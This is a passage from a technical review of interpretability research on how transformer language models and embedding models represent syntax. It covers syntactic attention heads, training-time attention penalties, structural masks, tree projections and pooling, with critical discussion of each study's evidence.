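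Activation patching gives more specific evidence that decoders use particular heads for grammar. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, examined filler-gap dependencies, in which a word stands far from the place where it belongs grammatically. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", so the place after "liked" (the gap) can stay empty and the sentence can end there. In "The man knows that the teacher liked", an object such as "her" has to follow.

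Kumon and Yanaka copied the output of one component at a time between the two versions and measured how far the prediction shifted from a full stop towards "her", or the reverse. In Pythia 1B, the same three heads in the middle layers stood out across seven constructions, including relative clauses and questions. Sentences linking a capital city to its country produced a different pattern, so these heads do more than carry information over a certain distance.

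To check this on other sentences, Kumon and Yanaka used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is grammatical. A model is correct if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. When they amplified the three heads by up to 50%, accuracy on the filler-gap sets rose or stayed the same. It also rose for other constructions, such as verbs separated from their subject by a distracting noun, which suggests that the heads help with long-distance grammatical relations more generally.

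Kumon and Yanaka found no such shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which must be licensed by another word such as "no" or "only". For example, "No student has ever left" is grammatical, but "The student has ever left" is not. The components with the largest effects differed from one licensing construction to another. They suggest that this is because these words require a mixture of grammar and meaning.

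Results also vary between models and languages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablations of individual units instead of whole heads in seven language models. Removing the 1% of units most relevant to a grammatical phenomenon lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The drop for the relevant units was 20.9% in a Gemma model but only 0.8% in a DeepSeek model. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating the components most sensitive to hierarchical structure had about the same effect on Italian sentences as ablating random components.

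### The sudden rise of syntactic attention in training

Ablation can also make a vestigial head look important. Later layers may have learned to cancel the head's output, so removing that output makes predictions worse. Chen and colleagues therefore observed and altered syntactic attention during training.

"Sudden Drops in the Loss" studies three BERT-base models trained from scratch with different random seeds. It calls the tendency of heads to specialise in particular grammatical relations "syntactic attention structure", and measures it by the average accuracy of the best head for each relation. In all three runs, this score rose abruptly and then levelled off. The rise coincided with the start of a steep drop in the prediction loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps.

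Accuracy on BLiMP also rose abruptly, but later, while the loss was still falling. BERT doesn't predict sentences from left to right, so Chen and colleagues scored each sentence by hiding each token in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens. A model passes an item if, for example, it scores "These patients do respect themselves" higher than "These patients do respect himself". The order of events stayed the same when they replaced both accuracies with continuous measures, so the sudden rises don't come only from counting answers as right or wrong.

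Grammatical accuracy may have risen after syntactic attention because it depended on that attention, but many things change in a network during a steep drop in loss. At the same point in training, BERT also became much better at predicting a hidden word from short and long stretches of surrounding text. Learning to use nearby words could have produced both syntactic attention and better grammar.

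Patching effects also develop faster for some constructions than for others. Kumon and Yanaka compared embedded questions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", with pseudo-clefts, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is …", which are about 15 times rarer. In Pythia 1B, the effects for embedded questions were close to their final size by step 4,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below their final size at step 10,000. Both constructions eventually relied on the same heads.

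### Training with less or more syntactic attention

To test the causal role of syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L(x) = L(prediction) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

The sums run over each word xᵢ and its dependents xⱼ, as identified by an automatic parser, and each maximum is taken over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. Suppose the largest attention weight from "dogs" to "chase" in any head is 0.9, and the largest from "chase" to "dogs" is 0.6. This link then adds 1.5 to γ and, with λ = 0.001, adds 0.0015 to the loss. Because the formula uses the maximum, the penalty is small only if the weight is low in all 144 heads, so moving the link to another head doesn't avoid it.

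The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Chen and colleagues tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

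Suppression prevented the abrupt rise in BLiMP accuracy, and Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical capabilities. "Necessary" is too strong for most of what BLiMP measures, because the suppressed model keeps about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. The ordinary model scores 0.74 and the suppressed model 0.67, while guessing scores 0.50. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

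Promoting syntactic attention didn't raise the model's grammar score above 0.74, as it should have if more syntactic attention meant better grammar. It also made the model much worse at predicting words. Chen and colleagues also found no significant correlation between syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy across 25 ordinarily trained versions of BERT that differ only in their random seed.

Syntactic attention could still play a causal role despite the missing correlation. All 25 models were trained normally, so they may all have had enough syntactic attention that the remaining differences didn't affect their grammar. The promoted models give some support for such a threshold, because their BLiMP accuracy began to rise before syntactic attention had levelled off. A threshold would explain why removing syntactic attention hurts performance while adding more doesn't help.

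The larger problem is that the penalty affects more than syntax. In the Penn Treebank, about half of all dependency links join neighbouring words, as the score of Hewitt and Manning's left-to-right chain implies. If the training text is similar, about half of the penalised pairs are neighbours, and a positional head that always attends to the next word also incurs the penalty. Chen and colleagues' analysis supports this, because nearby words no longer received most of the attention in the suppressed model.

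As the formula is written, the penalty could add as much as 0.8 to a prediction loss of about 2 for an input with 400 links. Some of the damage could therefore come from restricting attention in general, or from losing local context, which models also need for BLiMP. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close together but not grammatically linked.

Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may affect something entangled with syntactic attention, but reply that it targets syntax directly and that grammatical accuracy rose after syntactic attention emerged, even when they shifted the timing. This makes a link between the two more likely. It doesn't separate the effect of syntactic attention from that of attention to nearby words, since the penalty would delay both.

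Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss of the four conditions, and syntactic attention then rose earlier and further than in ordinary training. The gains on GLUE and BLiMP were not significant, and the advantage in loss faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as competition between two strategies. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss began to drop steeply at around 6,000 steps, much earlier than usual, and the model first improved at predicting words from long contexts. They infer that the model was using the general topic of a passage before it used the words next to the gap.

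Models did worst on every measure when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty during this early drop. When they lifted it later, syntactic attention did not rise abruptly. These results suggest that how a model uses attention can depend on what it learns first, and that the heads in a trained BERT are therefore partly a product of its training history.

### Syntactic heads and human reading times

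The same kind of penalty has a similar effect on small decoders. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* uses it to study how well a language model's predictions match human reading. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, so researchers calculate each word's surprisal, −log P(word | earlier words), and test how much it improves a statistical model of reading times. The improvement grows early in the language model's training, peaks around the time specialised heads appear, and then usually shrinks, although the language model keeps getting better at predicting text.

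If syntactic heads caused the decline, removing them should restore the fit. The study ablated one head at a time in five models, at five points in training, and compared the change in fit with how syntactic the head was. It did the same for induction heads, which copy earlier text. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next word.

Removing the more syntactic heads near the time they appear in training tended to improve the fit in the small GPT-2 models but worsen it in the Pythia models. The pattern was roughly the opposite for induction heads. More than half of the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation, and the study reports that none of the correlations survives a correction for the number of tests. This is surprising because the strongest result for induction heads, a correlation of 0.70 across the 48 heads of Pythia-70M,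 would normally survive such a correction. The correlations for syntactic heads were either weaker or based on far fewer heads.

Suppression during training had a clearer effect. In two-layer GPT-2 models, penalising attention between grammatically linked words lowered both syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy, as it did in BERT. But it tended to improve the fit to reading times at the end of training, and did so more consistently than penalising induction. The study concludes that the appearance of specialised heads changes what the model learns next, and that this later learning causes most of the decline in fit.

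Syntactic attention can therefore improve a model's grammatical judgements while making its predictions less like those of human readers. The contrast between the two experiments also matters for ablation, because removing a head from a trained model tests what the head does now, whereas suppression during training also prevents the model from learning what it would have learned by using it.

### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

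Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a simpler task with an exactly defined hierarchical structure. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was compatible with two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, at every point from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening brackets.

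The string "())(" passes the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it fails the nesting rule because closing brackets outnumber opening ones after the third bracket. Li and colleagues tested the trained models on strings like this to see which rule each had learned.

They call a head hierarchical if its attention weights reliably separate the positions that violate the nesting rule from those that don't. There are two types. A violation-detecting head gives more weight to the violations, so in "())(" it would attend most to the third bracket. A sign-matching head attends to positions with the same status as the last one. The last bracket of "())(" brings the count back into balance and so isn't a violation, which means this head would give more weight to the first, second and fourth brackets.

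Models with either violation-detecting or sign-matching heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues then replaced all attention weights with equal ones. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads implement the rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads, which were by far the more common type. The sign-matching heads had therefore been making models less likely to follow the rule, even though models that had them followed it more often. Ablating single heads, or replacing attention with its average, gave the same pattern.

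A general bias toward answering "incorrect" is unlikely to explain the gain in accuracy on the new strings. Such a bias would raise accuracy on them, because they all violate the nesting rule, but it would also lower accuracy on ordinary strings, half of which are correct. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average.

That small drop should be interpreted cautiously, because the effect of ablation on ordinary strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. A head that appears useless on everyday sentences might therefore matter for a rare construction.

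They also trained 79 models to turn English statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Heads that attended to that auxiliary again predicted which models had learned the grammatical rule instead of moving the first auxiliary. This time, ablation left the models' behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged.

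Li and colleagues argue that attention heads can reveal which rule a model has learned even if they don't carry it out. This is a reasonable defence of comparing attention with parse trees across many models, but it doesn't support interpreting an individual syntactic head as a step in the model's computation. A pattern that can mislead in a three-layer model can presumably also mislead in BERT, although brackets are far simpler than sentences.

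### Forcing attention to follow a parse tree

One can also build the tree into the model. A syntactic language model predicts a sentence together with its constituency tree, written as a single sequence. For "dogs chase big cats", the sequence is

(S dogs (VP chase (NP big cats NP) VP) S)

where "(NP" opens a noun phrase and "NP)" closes it. An ordinary decoder can learn such sequences without any change to its attention.

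A structural mask goes further by making the attention graph follow the parse tree. When the noun phrase closes, its closing token may attend only to the contents of the phrase, so its vector becomes a summary of "big cats". The mask then hides "big" and "cats" from all later tokens, which can reach them only through the summary. When the verb phrase closes, its closing token combines "chase" with that summary, and the last closing token adds "dogs".

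*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared masked and unmasked versions. The researchers also trained models with meaningless pause tokens after every word, to separate the benefit of the tree from that of a longer sequence. The table shows some of their models with 500 million parameters, trained on BBC news articles. The agreement tests check, for instance, whether a verb matches its subject. Summarisation scores measure overlap with a reference summary, and lower perplexity means better prediction of text.

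| Model | BLiMP | Agreement | Summarisation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 72.3 | 64.9 | 23.1 | 14.0 |
| Words with two pause tokens each | 72.7 | 64.9 | 23.4 | 14.0 |
| Tree, ordinary attention | 83.7 | 75.4 | 23.6 | 13.9 |
| Tree, mask on phrase summaries only | 83.2 | 70.2 | 22.1 | 14.0 |
| Tree, full mask | 83.3 | 84.2 | 20.7 | 15.5 |
| Tree, full mask in half of the heads | 83.4 | 84.2 | 23.3 | 13.8 |

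Adding the tree raised BLiMP accuracy by 11 points, and the pause tokens show that this gain didn't come from the longer sequence. The mask added nothing further, although at 100 million parameters it had raised accuracy by about two points over the same tree with ordinary attention. Any benefit from the mask therefore seems to fade as models grow.

The full mask made the model clearly worse at summarising and at predicting text. Under this mask, later words have to rely on a single summary vector for a phrase such as "big cats", whereas ordinary attention can return to the word "cats" when the exact word matters. When Wang and colleagues masked only half of the heads, most of the loss in performance disappeared and perplexity was the lowest of all. Heads that follow the tree can therefore be useful alongside heads that don't.

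On the agreement tests, the mask beat the same tree with ordinary attention by only five items, judging by the percentages, which match whole numbers out of 57. On tests of whether the model anticipates large parts of a sentence, such as a second clause, the full mask scored 73.9, the tree with ordinary attention 85.9 and the model with words alone 94.6.

The large gain on BLiMP should also be treated with some caution, because the models with trees receive grammatical information during the test that the other models don't. They score each sentence by summing its probability over up to 300 parses from a separate parser trained on a treebank.

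The advantage was much smaller for models with one billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens of more varied text. The best tree model scored 81.8 on BLiMP, against 79.7 for words alone and 80.8 for the better of the two pause-token models. On 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best tree model averaged 55.9 and the best pause-token model 55.8. Because the training data also differed, we can't attribute the smaller gap to size alone.

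All the models at this scale used ordinary attention, which leaves open how a structural mask would perform in a larger model. Masks also slow training and require a parse of every training sentence. In an earlier implementation, the masked models processed text at 61 to 66% of the speed of ordinary ones.

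## Whether sentence embeddings are composed along the parse tree

A structural mask forces a model to combine words along a parse tree. Researchers can test whether an ordinary transformer does the same by building a second network that can only combine words along a tree and measuring how closely it reproduces the transformer's vectors. If a network built on (dogs (chase (big cats))) reproduces them closely and networks built on other trees don't, the transformer acts as if it composed the sentence in that order. Pandey took the trees from a treebank, while Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, searched for the tree that fits each sentence best.

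### One module for each grammar rule

Pandey's tree-shaped networks, trained to imitate a transformer's sentence embeddings, have one module for each rule of the Penn Treebank's grammar. The module for a verb phrase made of a verb and a noun phrase takes their two vectors, placed end to end, and returns one vector of 768 numbers. Adding the two vectors instead would have taken less computation, but the module could not then have treated the verb differently from its object.

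Pandey tried three kinds of module: a single linear transformation, a linear transformation followed by a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and two linear transformations with a ReLU between them. If the linear modules did as well as the two-layer ones, that would suggest that the transformer combines phrases linearly.

Memory limits kept the experiment small. Pandey selected treebank sentences whose trees had a height of four or five and used only the most common rules. That left 1,250 trees for training and 244 for validation, with 273 rules and therefore 273 modules. The tree for "dogs chase big cats" has a height of five if the root, parts of speech and words all count as levels. Trees this shallow leave little room for a subordinate clause, so the data contain few of the links between distant words that best separate syntax from word order.

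Five embedding models served as teachers: BERT, MPNet and three sizes of the retrieval model GTR-T5. For each one, Pandey divided the squared error on the validation sentences by the average squared distance between two sentence embeddings.

| Embedding model | Linear | Linear and ReLU | Two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, marker token | 0.765 | 4.17 | 0.625 |
| MPNet-base | 0.606 | 0.963 | 0.538 |
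| GTR-T5-base | 0.541 | 0.844 | 0.499 |
| GTR-T5-large | 0.550 | 0.898 | 0.502 |
| GTR-T5-xl | 0.536 | 0.775 | 0.498 |

Pandey suggests reading these scores as the portion of the variance that the modules fail to explain. On that reading, the linear modules would explain 46% of the variance in GTR-T5-xl's embeddings. But the average squared distance between two embeddings is twice their variance:

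E‖y − y′‖² = 2 · E‖y − μ‖²

where y and y′ are the embeddings of two randomly chosen sentences and μ is the average embedding. A network that ignored its input and returned μ for every sentence would therefore score about 0.5. The share of variance explained is 1 minus twice the score, which is −7% for the linear modules on GTR-T5-xl and −53% on BERT. The best result in the table, 0.498, corresponds to 0.4%.

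None of these networks reproduced the embeddings appreciably better than a constant vector would. The two-layer scores for GTR-T5 all lie between 0.498 and 0.502, which is what we'd expect if the modules had learned to return nearly the same vector every time. They might instead have captured some real differences between sentences and added an equal amount of error elsewhere. The average error can't distinguish these cases, but we could by checking whether each imitation is closer to its own sentence's embedding than to those of other sentences.

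The failure is weak evidence about the transformers, because the training setup made it hard for the modules to succeed. The linear modules had about a million parameters each, well over 200 million in total, to fit 1,250 sentences, and Pandey notes that the networks for GTR-T5 clearly overfitted. All fifteen combinations of teacher and module used the same learning rate, which Pandey had chosen by trial on BERT. The linear modules did worse than the constant even though the table gives each network's best score at any point in training. The very high scores in the middle column are probably due to the ReLU at the end of each module, which prevents it from outputting the negative numbers that are common in sentence embeddings.

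Pandey's ranking of the teachers is no more reliable. It rates GTR-T5's embeddings as the most compositional, followed by MPNet's and then BERT's. But the modules for BERT started from its input word vectors, while those for the other models started from the whole model's output for each word on its own. The differences in the table may just reflect how close each network came to returning the average vector.

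Pandey doesn't report a comparison with the same modules arranged along random or right-branching trees. Without one, even a good score might have reflected only the tendency of English phrases to branch to the right.

### Is the composition linear?

The two-layer modules did not always improve much on the linear ones. Pandey infers from this that composition along syntactic lines is largely linear, and that transformers need their non-linear parts mainly for phrases whose meaning isn't the sum of their words. The scores can't support that inference, because a small gap between the two kinds of module is no evidence about how the transformer combines words when both do about as well as a constant, or worse.

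The claim itself is quite specific, though, and other work bears on it. Leaving out constant terms and the modules for parts of speech, a linear network computes this vector for "dogs chase big cats":

S₁·dogs + S₂(V₁·chase + V₂(N₁·big + N₂·cats))

where S₁ and S₂ are the two halves of the sentence module, V₁ and V₂ belong to the verb phrase and N₁ and N₂ to the noun phrase. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum with one term per word, in which each word's vector is multiplied by matrices that depend only on its place in the tree. The network can tell "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", because subjects and objects go through different matrices. But the term for "big" is the same in "big cats" and "big mistakes". If "big" changes its meaning with the noun, a linear network misses it.

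Sums of this kind can approximate embeddings fairly well without a parse tree. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four concepts from a list of 47. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels location, theatre name and genre. They averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same labels and learned one vector per concept. Then they predicted the average for a held-out combination by adding its concept vectors.

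Although the labels have no order or grammar, their sums matched the embeddings better than sums based on shuffled labels did, for a Sentence-BERT model, an OpenAI embedding model and Llama 2. Averaging over sentences also removes most differences in wording and structure, so the experiment shows that topics compose additively but doesn't show what syntax adds. The plain sum is still a baseline that a linear network built on parse trees should beat before anyone attributes the network's results to the tree.

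*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compares ways to predict the embedding of a two-word compound from the embeddings of its parts. Predictions were as good for invented compounds such as "zoodough" as for existing ones. The paper concludes that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training data, but the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A model can't have memorised "zoodough", but it may have learned from other words how to combine "zoo" with "dough", and only a test on untrained models would rule that out.

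Pandey also examined, by itself, one module trained to combine determiners with nouns. Its error was lowest for determiners ("the", "a"), higher for quantifiers such as "several", and higher still for adjectives. Pandey had predicted this order because quantifiers seem to lie between determiners and adjectives. But any module does best on inputs that resemble its training data. If quantifier vectors are closer than adjective vectors to determiner vectors, the order would be the same whatever the module had learned about composition.

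### Searching for the best tree

Murty and colleagues avoid both the training and the treebank. Their method relies on the fact that a network working strictly upwards along a tree computes a phrase's vector only from the words in that phrase. In such a network, "big cats" has the same vector in "dogs chase big cats" as in "I saw big cats". A transformer's vector for a phrase can depend on every word in the sentence, but the less it changes with the surrounding words, the more the phrase behaves like a unit of a tree.

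To measure this for a phrase p in a sentence S, they first run the encoder normally and pool the final vectors of the words in p. They then run it again with a mask that stops the words in p from attending to anything outside it, and pool the vectors in the same way. The distance between the two results is the span contextual invariance:

SCI(S, p) = d(v, ṽ)

where v is the phrase's vector in the full sentence, ṽ is its vector behind the mask, and d is one minus the cosine similarity. Despite the name, a low value means high invariance. The score for a whole tree is the sum over all its phrases.

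"Dogs chase big cats" has five possible binary trees. Suppose the values are 0.05 for "big cats", 0.10 for "chase big cats", 0.25 for "dogs chase", 0.35 for "chase big" and 0.40 for "dogs chase big". Single words and the whole sentence add the same amount to every tree, so we can ignore them.

| Tree | Sum for the inner phrases |
|---|---|
| (dogs (chase (big cats))) | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| ((dogs chase) (big cats)) | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 |
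| (dogs ((chase big) cats)) | 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 |
| (((dogs chase) big) cats) | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 |
| ((dogs (chase big)) cats) | 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 |

The top row is the tree projection, which here agrees with the treebank. The average sum over all five trees is 0.46, which is 0.31 higher than the projection's sum. Murty and colleagues use this difference to measure how tree-like the encoder is. They compare the projection with other trees because an encoder that ignored context would have a sum of zero for every tree, even though it isn't tree-like. The number of trees grows very quickly with sentence length, so in practice they approximate the best tree by splitting the sentence at the best point, then splitting each part again.

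Their theorem connects these sums to the networks in Pandey's experiment. For any set of sentences, the best possible tree-structured network has a total error no greater than the sum of the lowest tree scores:

min error ≤ Σ over sentences of min over trees of SCI(S, T)

The proof uses a hypothetical tree-structured network that returns exactly ṽ for every phrase. This network's error is the SCI sum by definition, so the best tree-structured network's error is at most that sum. The two are equal if the masked vector is also the best single vector for representing a phrase across all its contexts. Murty and colleagues found this approximately true on two of their three datasets.

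The imagined network must be large enough to return the right vector for every phrase in the data, and the proof allows it to do so by memorising them. A low sum therefore guarantees only that some tree-structured network fits these sentences. Pandey's validation set tested whether a compact one would fit new sentences, which a low sum doesn't guarantee.

Two features of the method could also influence the trees it finds. Murty and colleagues often let words attend outside the phrase in the lower layers and applied the mask only above a threshold layer, because this gave better parses. They chose the threshold by comparing the results with the correct trees, so these experiments depended partly on annotation. The method may also be biased towards trees that branch in one direction. Every phrase in a right-branching tree reaches the end of the sentence, so outside words can affect it from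 only one side. An encoder that only mixed neighbouring words could therefore look somewhat tree-like.

### Eight small encoders

Murty and colleagues trained eight encoders, each with a small decoder, on three tasks. In COGS, the model translates simple English sentences into logical form. In M-PCFGSET, it carries out nested instructions for rearranging lists, such as "copy" and "reverse". GeoQuery consists of questions about American geography. They trained encoders with two, four and six layers on each task, except that they left out the six-layer model on GeoQuery because its 434 training questions were too few.

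Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training; the four-layer encoder for GeoQuery did not. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the projected trees also moved closer to the correct ones. The final agreement looks less impressive when compared with that of simple rules. The table gives bracketing F1 as a percentage.

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
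| Always right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The right-branching rule clearly outperforms the encoders' trees on two datasets and practically ties with them on the third. So the encoders had become more tree-like, but their trees matched the reference syntax no better than a rule that ignores the words.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the projected trees describe something real. Murty and colleagues added noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's final vector changed. The noisy word was either in the same projected phrase as the other word or outside the phrase at the same distance. In six of the eight encoders, noise inside the phrase had a significantly larger effect. With phrases from random trees, the two effects were similar. Since the distances were equal, a preference for nearby words can't explain the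 difference. However, the phrases came from the model's own projection, so the result supports the idea that encoders group words, but not that they form the groups a linguist would draw.

Tree-like encoders also tended to generalise better. Across training checkpoints of the four-layer models on COGS and GeoQuery, the tree scores were better predictors of accuracy on new combinations of familiar words than accuracy on ordinary test examples was. Many things improve together during training, so this correlation doesn't show that tree-like encoding causes better generalisation, but the scores could help with choosing between checkpoints.

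All these encoders learned to produce logical forms or results from sentences, which practically requires working out the sentences' structure. When Murty and colleagues instead trained encoders on COGS and GeoQuery to predict hidden words, as BERT does, only two or three of the five became more tree-like (the paper's caption and text differ), and none moved towards the correct syntax. Murty and colleagues limit this conclusion to small amounts of data. BERT learned from far more text, and Perturbed Masking found a loose match between syntax and the influences among its words.

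### Tree-like results from attention that isn't a tree

Tree projections do not show whether a transformer's attention pattern is shaped like a tree. Murty and colleagues call a transformer functionally tree-like if a tree-structured network can reproduce its vectors, and topologically tree-like if its attention pattern has the shape of a tree. For the sentence "red apples are delicious", their appendix shows one transformer that is tree-like in both senses, one that is tree-like in neither, and one that is tree-like only functionally.

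A linear example shows how the third case can arise. Suppose a tree-structured network combines "red" with "apples", combines "are" with "delicious", and then joins the two phrases:

A(B·red + C·apples) + D(E·are + F·delicious)

Multiplied out, this is

AB·red + AC·apples + DE·are + DF·delicious

A single attention layer with four heads could compute the second line by having each head collect one word directly into the marker's vector. The result is the same, but the attention graph is a star with four lines, and no position represents "red apples" as a phrase. If Pandey is right that composition is mostly linear, then tree-shaped attention is largely unnecessary, and the attention graph is unlikely to reveal the parse tree.

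Large weights on tokens with short value vectors can also make attention look less like a tree than the information it moves.

Murty and colleagues rule out the fourth combination, tree-shaped attention without tree-like function. They argue that if words attend only to words in their own phrase, the phrase's vector can't depend on anything outside it. The argument is sound for a graph with no edges from outside the phrase. But in a trained encoder every attention weight is above zero, and researchers call a pattern tree-shaped when its largest weights form a tree. The smaller weights may still carry enough information from outside a phrase to change its vector.

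So neither a good nor a poor match between attention weights and a treebank establishes whether sentence embeddings are composed along the parse tree.

### What an average can preserve

Many embedding models average the final vectors of all tokens. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes how this discards the spread of the token vectors, so two sentences whose vectors have the same mean get the same embedding, even if the vectors are spread differently.

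Averaging also discards which vector belonged to which word. With plain word vectors, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would have identical averages. Any difference between the two sentences' averages must come from the transformer's layers, which can give "dogs" a different vector as a subject than as an object.

Embedding models do mark such roles. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, a 2025 study of sentence embeddings, simple linear probes recovered parts of speech and dependency labels from the token vectors of MPNet, E5 and MiniLM almost as well as non-linear ones. But a role that a model marks by simple addition disappears in the average:

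(dogs + subject) + (cats + object) = (cats + subject) + (dogs + object)

Both sides contain the same four vectors, so the pooled embedding couldn't show who chased whom, even though every label could be recovered by probing the tokens one at a time. To preserve that information, the model has to mark the role in a way that depends on the word, for instance by multiplying subject and object vectors by different matrices, as Pandey's linear modules do. High probe accuracy on token vectors therefore isn't evidence that the sentence embedding keeps the syntax.

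Pandey's Syntactic MeanPool uses the parse tree to average word embeddings. It averages the words within each phrase first, then averages the phrases. For "dogs chase big cats", "dogs" gets a weight of 1/2, "chase" 1/4, and "big" and "cats" 1/8 each. A plain average would give each word 1/4. Pandey tested the method on BERT and on CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one space. Some tests used pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as "mug in grass" and "grass in mug".

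| Measure | Average along the tree | Plain average | Marker token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between paired captions, BERT | 3.21 | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings, BERT | 0.302 | 0.476 | 0.203 |
| Distance between paired captions, CLIP | 0.382 | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Score for matching captions to pictures, CLIP | 6.00 | 7.75 | 8.25 |

Weighting words by the parse tree moved the paired captions further apart, which necessarily happens when the swapped words trade a large weight for a small one. But BERT's tree-weighted embeddings agreed less with human ratings than a plain average did, and CLIP matched fewer captions to the right pictures. Pandey points out that CLIP was trained using a single token's vector, so neither kind of average matches its training. There is also no obvious semantic reason to give a one-word subject half the weight in the embedding.

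A model trained to combine words along the tree might do better. Pandey planned this for CLIP but could not get the training to work. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) continues the idea with a sentence encoder that composes along the syntax using a recursive hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights.

### Pooling and word order in decoders

Newer embedding models often start from a decoder, where the choice of pooling also decides which words can have the most influence. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives limits on this influence from a product of attention matrices, A, much like attention rollout. For an input word i in a text of n tokens, the sensitivity of the embedding is at most

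K · Aₙᵢ for the last token

(K/n) · Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ for an average

where K is a constant that depends on the model. These are upper limits. A word with a small entry in A can't affect the embedding much, but one with a large entry needn't affect it at all.

An example with three tokens and two layers shows the difference. Each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and the residual connection uses Abnar and Zuidema's equal split. The limits, leaving out K, are as follows.

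| Embedding | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The last token's vector gives extra weight to the last word, because the residual connection preserves that token's own content. The average of the token vectors gives extra weight to the first word, because every later vector contains some of it. Both effects depend on word position rather than grammar.

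In *M3DR* (2025), an embedding model based on Google's decoder Gemma 3 scored 49.3 when the embedding came from the last token and 35.9 when it was an average over tokens. The task was to find images of documents, so the gap may differ for single sentences.

*ReverseEOL* (2026) makes a more drastic change by feeding a decoder its text backwards. It reports that the embedding of the reversed text differs markedly from the ordinary one, and that combining the two improves results across standard benchmarks. Combining two ordinary embeddings from different prompts does not have this benefit. The decoder's vectors clearly depend on word order, which is necessary but far from sufficient for capturing English syntax. The causal mask alone would produce this dependence, because reversing the text changes which words can attend to which. For example, "chase" can then attend to its object "cats" but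 no longer to its subject "dogs".

### Which words make two sentences similar

Another way to study an embedding is to find which words account for its similarity to another embedding. If an embedding were a sum of word vectors, the dot product of two embeddings would split into one term for each pair of words, with one word from each sentence. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended this decomposition to transformers. They move each sentence's vectors in small steps from a neutral input of padding tokens to the actual sentence, average the gradients of the embedding along the way, and multiply the results for the two sentences. This gives each pair of tokens a score, and the scores add up to the similarity, up to a small numerical error.

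In one example, the model matched "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. This suggests it had combined the two words, though a table that pairs words across sentences doesn't show the order in which the model combines words within a sentence.

A few pairs often dominated the similarity score, and most of these involved nouns and verbs. Over 1,000 examples, the top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues needed at least 78% of all pairs to account for the similarity reliably, so the less prominent words evidently matter too.

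Exact attributions required extra training, which lowered the best model's correlation with human ratings from 87.6 to 85.9. For that model, the calculation was also too slow to trace the similarity back to the input words, so most results concern vectors in the upper layers, which already mix information from several words. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, similarly warn that when a method matches final token vectors, a match between two vectors isn't necessarily a match between the words at those positions. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) used relevance propagation to score pairs of words, and applied the scores to grammatical interactions, among other things.

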